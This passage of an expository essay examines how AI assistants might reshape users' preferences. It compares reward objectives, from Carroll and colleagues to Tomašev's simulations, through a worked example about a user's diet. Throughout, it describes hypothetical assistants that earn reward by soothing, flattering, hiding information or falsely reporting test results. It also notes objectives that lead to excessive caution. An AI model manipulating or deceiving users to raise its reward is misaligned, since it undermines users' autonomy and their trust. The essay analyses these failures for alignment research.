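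The assistant may also have helped cause the change. In a second version of the case, developers have trained it to maximise Alice's later satisfaction, and it receives more reward for soothing her worries about her health than for encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

Suppose that each week for ten weeks the assistant can provide healthy food and refuse anything else, soothe Alice's worries and order fast food, or do nothing and let her feed herself. Alice starts out worried. If the assistant never soothes her, she stops worrying in week 7 and asks for fast food. If it does soothe her, she is carefree from the following week on. The table shows how she scores a week of each option.

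| | Healthy food | Soothing and fast food | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Carefree Alice | −5 | 15 | 0 |

If the assistant scores every week by Alice's initial preferences, it should refuse for all ten weeks. If it scores each week by her preferences that week, it should soothe her immediately, for a total of −10 + 9 × 15 = 125, compared with 120 for waiting until she asks.

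### Six other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare those two objectives with six others.

| Objective | How it judges a policy | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end score every week | Soothes her at once and orders fast food every week |
| Natural-shift reward | The preferences she would have had without the assistant score each week | Refuses until week 7, then orders |
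| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at the time score each week, but the policy must not change how they develop | Refuses until week 7, then orders |
| Myopic reward | Only the current week's score counts | Refuses until week 7, then orders |
| Privileged reward | One chosen reward function scores every week | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could come to have must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Orders fast food in three to five of the ten weeks |

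The case for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives the assistant even more reason to influence Alice than real-time reward does, because her objections at the start are ignored. Even over a single week, the assistant would earn the most reward by soothing her, since carefree Alice would score the week at 15, while worried Alice would score healthy food at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

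Natural-shift, constrained and myopic reward agree in the table, but they would differ if the assistant could teach Alice to cook so well that she still wanted healthy food in week 7. Under natural-shift reward, the assistant would then order fast food she didn't want, because it would score its choices by the carefree preferences she would have had without the lessons. Under constrained real-time reward, it couldn't have given the lessons at all, because they changed how her preferences developed. Under myopic reward, it would keep providing healthy food, but it would have had no reason to offer lessons whose benefits took more than a week to appear. A myopic assistant also can't treat Alice's original instruction as binding, because the instruction was meant to govern later weeks.

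Privileged reward works well if developers choose the right reward function, but how to choose it is the problem they started with. Worried Alice's function would have the assistant always refuse to order fast food, while carefree Alice's would have it order fast food from the first week. Developers might prefer the function of an ideal Alice who knew more and thought faster, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for humanity in 2004, but she doesn't exist, so they can't ask her what she wants. Even with the right function, the best policy can lead someone to dislike the life he ends up with, as happened with Derek the poet.

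ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could reach rates the policy at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects those that no other passing policy improves on for one function without making things worse for another. This resembles the unanimity rule of Bernheim and Rangel. If the assistant acts every week and orders fast food in *f* of the ten weeks, the totals are

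worried Alice: 10(10 − *f*) − 10*f* = 100 − 20*f*

carefree Alice: −5(10 − *f*) + 15*f* = 20*f* − 50.

Neither is negative if *f* is 3, 4 or 5. Refusing fast food until week 7 and then ordering it passes the test. So does soothing her at once, ordering fast food for the first four weeks, and then refusing it for the last six, although she wants it by then. The timing makes no difference in this example because each version of Alice scores all ten weeks by her own preferences.

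The compromise disappears if worried Alice scores a week of fast food at −40. She would then accept at most two such weeks, while carefree Alice would still insist on at least three, so the rule would permit only inaction. ParetoUD also gives a veto to versions of Alice who may never exist, including any that the assistant could produce only by manipulating her. A more persuasive assistant could produce more such versions, so the rule might permit it fewer actions.

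Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives risk either unwanted influence or excessive caution. They worked out the best policy under each objective for five other examples, including Bob's and Derek's. Six of the objectives led to a policy they considered undesirable in at least one example. The exceptions were constrained real-time reward, which led to the default action in all five, and ParetoUD, which led to it in four. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

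### The world without the assistant

Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. But other things would still influence Alice. Without the assistant, she might stop worrying in week 7 because of a burger chain's advertisements. Natural-shift reward would then have the assistant order the burgers because of that change, and constrained real-time reward would forbid it to counteract the advertisements.

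It's also unclear what doing nothing means. The assistant could ignore Alice's message, in which case she might order the food herself. It could refuse, which is what she first asked for. Or we could imagine that she had never had an assistant, which becomes harder the longer she has used one.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where defining it is especially hard. Comparison with the baseline is easier to defend as a way of measuring what the assistant has done than as a standard for what it should do. To find out whether the assistant made Alice carefree, we have to ask what she would have been like without it, whatever the causes. Constrained real-time reward and natural-shift reward also use that version of Alice as a guide to how the assistant should behave.

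### Removing the reward for changing her

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt try to stop a system from changing a person's preferences in order to raise its score. For example, an assistant might raise its score by changing what a user eats or by changing how she feels about the food. A path-specific objective gives it credit only for changing what she eats. Developers calculate the score from the food that results from the assistant's actions and the preferences the user would have had under a default policy.

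With inaction as the default, soothing Alice in week 1 is no longer worthwhile. Fast food in weeks 2 to 6 scores −10 a week instead of 15, so ordering it for all ten weeks totals 0, compared with 120 for waiting until week 7. Carroll and colleagues regard this objective as similar to natural-shift reward, and here the same policy is best under both.

The method removes the assistant's incentive to change Alice's preferences but doesn't penalise changing them, so they can still change as a side effect. Suppose two firms deliver the same healthy meals, and the slightly cheaper one puts burger vouchers in the bag. Within a fortnight, the vouchers weaken Alice's resolve. The assistant neither gains nor loses from this, so it picks the cheaper firm.

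Farquhar and his co-authors call a part of the world "stable" if actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to disturb it. Their method is safer where preferences are stable, but Carroll and colleagues point to Farquhar's own simulated recommender as evidence that preferences are not stable in many real settings. Once the vouchers have changed Alice's preferences, the assistant will also keep scoring her meals by her old ones.

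Developers must also decide what counts as a preference. If cooking lessons make healthy meals better for Alice by improving her skill, the method credits the assistant with the benefit, but it doesn't if the lessons work by changing her taste. Stigler and Becker's approach would attribute the whole effect to skill. If developers described every change in Alice that way, the method would have no changes of taste to exclude and would offer no protection.

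### How the change came about

An assistant could take account of why Alice's preferences changed instead of choosing between her earlier and later ones. Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) is about which such changes are legitimate. Alice may want fast food because her doctor told her that her blood tests are clear, because she is bored with salad, because of the burger chain's advertisements, or because the assistant falsely told her the tests were clear. The scores could be the same in all four cases.

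The assistant has good reason to order the food in the first case. In the last, it should tell Alice the truth before doing anything else. The boredom and advertising cases are harder. One possible test is whether Alice would still want the food after learning how she came to want it. Many bored people would, but some people targeted by advertising would not.

But Alice's view of what counts as fair influence can change too. After years with a soothing assistant, she might see nothing wrong with being soothed. The best reply is to check facts that don't depend on her approval, such as whether the assistant told her anything false, withheld her test results or discouraged her from seeing her doctor. The assistant can't change these facts by changing what she approves of. This reply works better against lies than against warmth, repetition or good timing, where people disagree about what is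 fair.

Alice's first instruction can also be seen as a preference about her own preferences. She may have expected to want fast food and wished that she wouldn't. David George's *Preference Pollution* (2001) argues that markets create desires that people would rather not have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express preferences about preferences only indirectly. They suggest allowing a reward function to score the change from one set of preferences to another.

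This could protect Alice with a small change to the numbers. If she scores being talked out of her worries at −30, the total real-time reward for soothing her in the first week falls from 125 to 95. The total for waiting until she asks is still 120, so the assistant waits.

However, the penalty would disappear if the assistant could first persuade her not to mind having her mind changed. Alice guarded against this by recording her wishes before the assistant had much chance to influence her. But this could bind her forever to a decision she made during a health scare. She could reduce that risk by allowing herself to cancel the instruction, for example after waiting two days and speaking to her doctor. The assistant would then follow a procedure she had chosen in advance and would not have to decide whether her earlier or later wishes were right.

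### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should target standards suited to an AI system's social role, rather than anyone's preferences. They say everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. For a general-purpose system, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant.

The right response to Alice would then depend on which kind of system she was using. A food delivery app might take the order. A health coach she had hired to keep her to a diet might refuse, or at least argue. A general assistant might remind her of her instruction, ask whether she wanted to cancel it, and do as she said. We would judge a person in each job the same way, without having to calculate whether the preferences of worried or carefree Alice should take priority.

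People's ideas of what makes a good assistant can also change. If millions of people get used to assistants that never refuse, they may come to see refusal as a fault. Companies that sell assistants would have reason to encourage this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that an assistant can change one user's mind in private more easily than it can change a standard that many people have publicly agreed on. People who don't use the product can also object to the standard. This defence is weaker if most people get their advice from the same few systems.

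### Conditions on the whole course of change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose rules for that influence. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. The assistant they propose tries to improve its estimate of Alice's well-being over time, but only through policies that meet five conditions. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the assistant's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how options are presented, because developers and institutions control the design.

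The first condition, inner coherence, limits conflict between layers of Alice's preferences, which range from cravings through practical goals and identity to values. If *D*(*t*) measures the conflict in week *t*, the assistant must satisfy

Σ γ^*t* *D*(*t*) ≤ ε,

where γ reduces the weight of later weeks and ε is the tolerance. Alice's craving for burgers conflicts with her goal of eating well. The assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her to resist the craving, but it could also persuade her to drop the goal.

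Reflective endorsement requires that Alice not greatly regret what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. Soothing passes this test for the same reason it does well under final reward.

Bounded influence limits how far a user's expected preferences may differ from those under a baseline policy, both at each moment and in total. Suppose Alice's concern for her health, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 5 without the assistant, and the limits are 2 in any week and 12 in total. Soothing her until her concern falls to 0 breaks the weekly limit. Cooking lessons that raise her concern to 6 stay within it, but they add 1 to the total every week their effect lasts, so they break the total limit in week 13. The rule therefore restricts lasting improvements as well as lasting harm.

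The formula has other gaps. The limit at each moment restricts distance from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden change of 2, even though Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. The formula also compares averages, so a policy with equal chances of leaving Alice at 0 or at 10 would appear to have no influence on her.

Epistemic integrity prohibits the assistant from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape Alice's preferences. For example, it may not soothe her by saying that a dangerous cholesterol level is harmless. The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the assistant to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Her contradictory instructions are a good reason to be unsure, so it might order tonight's meal but leave her original instruction in force for tomorrow.

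Reflective endorsement is especially open to the objection that the assistant can influence the standard used to judge it. The best reply is that Kanwal and Tran also set other conditions, and the policy would fail one of them if the assistant won Alice's approval through a false belief or a very large change in her preferences. An honest assistant that gradually persuaded her could still meet every condition, but an honest friend who did the same could meet them too.

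How well this works depends on the limits and baseline that designers choose. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are value judgements, and that a baseline without intervention suits some cases badly, such as addiction. For teaching, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. The proposal is a sketch, and they have not tested whether the quantities it needs can be measured.

### A population of assistants

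If everyone has an assistant like Alice's, the assistants may also affect the society that Alice adapts to. Tomašev and colleagues simulate 1,000 people with personal assistants. They describe each person's values with 60 numbers, 40 on scales shared by the whole society and 20 on local scales. As in the simpler version described earlier, each person's values are pulled by her assistant's record and her own experience. In this version, they also move a little, both at random and towards her neighbours' values. The environment changes gradually or suddenly, and people do better the closer their values are to those that suit it.

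Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for one user in a steadily changing environment, a stronger pull from the assistant always increases the total error of user and assistant. In the earlier example, the user lagged 0.3 behind her environment when the assistant's pull α was 0.2. Raising α to 0.8 triples her lag to 0.9, but the gap between her values and the assistant's record stays at 0.1. Her use of the assistant depends only on that gap, so with the default settings she would use it about 95 per cent of the time at either value of α.

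Sudden changes produce a similar result. In the simulations, people took longer to recover when the assistant's pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and the assistant updated its record by less than a tenth of the gap at each step.

Society itself may also slow down. Tomašev and colleagues let institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. If outside forces alone would change the environment at speed *v*, its actual speed becomes

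*v* / [1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)],

where *w* is how fast people learn from experience and λ is how fast assistants update their records. With κ equal to *w*, society changes at half speed when assistants have no pull, and at a third when α equals λ.

In the model, distinct groups also converge on a single average when people influence each other strongly. Assistants do not cause this convergence, because the result assumes a fixed environment, in which their records of users eventually become accurate and they stop influencing those users. In an extension of the model, however, values chosen by a developer draw groups together even without strong social influence. Role-based standards carry the same risk if one company writes them for everyone.

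As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user's values are far from those that suit her environment, an assistant should weaken its pull and also update its record of her values faster. If it only weakened its pull, it would later pull her back towards the values in its outdated record. The proposal would help Alice if her illness had passed and she was adjusting to better health. But if she is still ill, her request for fast food takes her further from the values that suit her. The assistant would then weaken its pull and quickly adopt her new preference, just when its old record might have helped her. The proof that a weaker pull is better doesn't cover this case, because it leaves out temptation.

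Assistants can also shift the standard. When institutions follow people's values, assistants that slow changes in those values also slow changes in the environment that people are supposed to adapt to. People could then be well adapted to a society whose development their own assistants had slowed. Under the model, Alice might even be better off giving up cooking if everyone around her did.

Tomašev and colleagues avoid part of this objection because they don't claim that fitting in is morally right, and they say that resisting society can be morally necessary. Their best reply is that parts of the environment change for reasons assistants don't control. An assistant can persuade Alice to worry less about fast food, but it can't persuade away the effect of fast food on her arteries. Her blood tests provide a standard that persuasion can't alter, although they don't determine how much she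 should care about her health.
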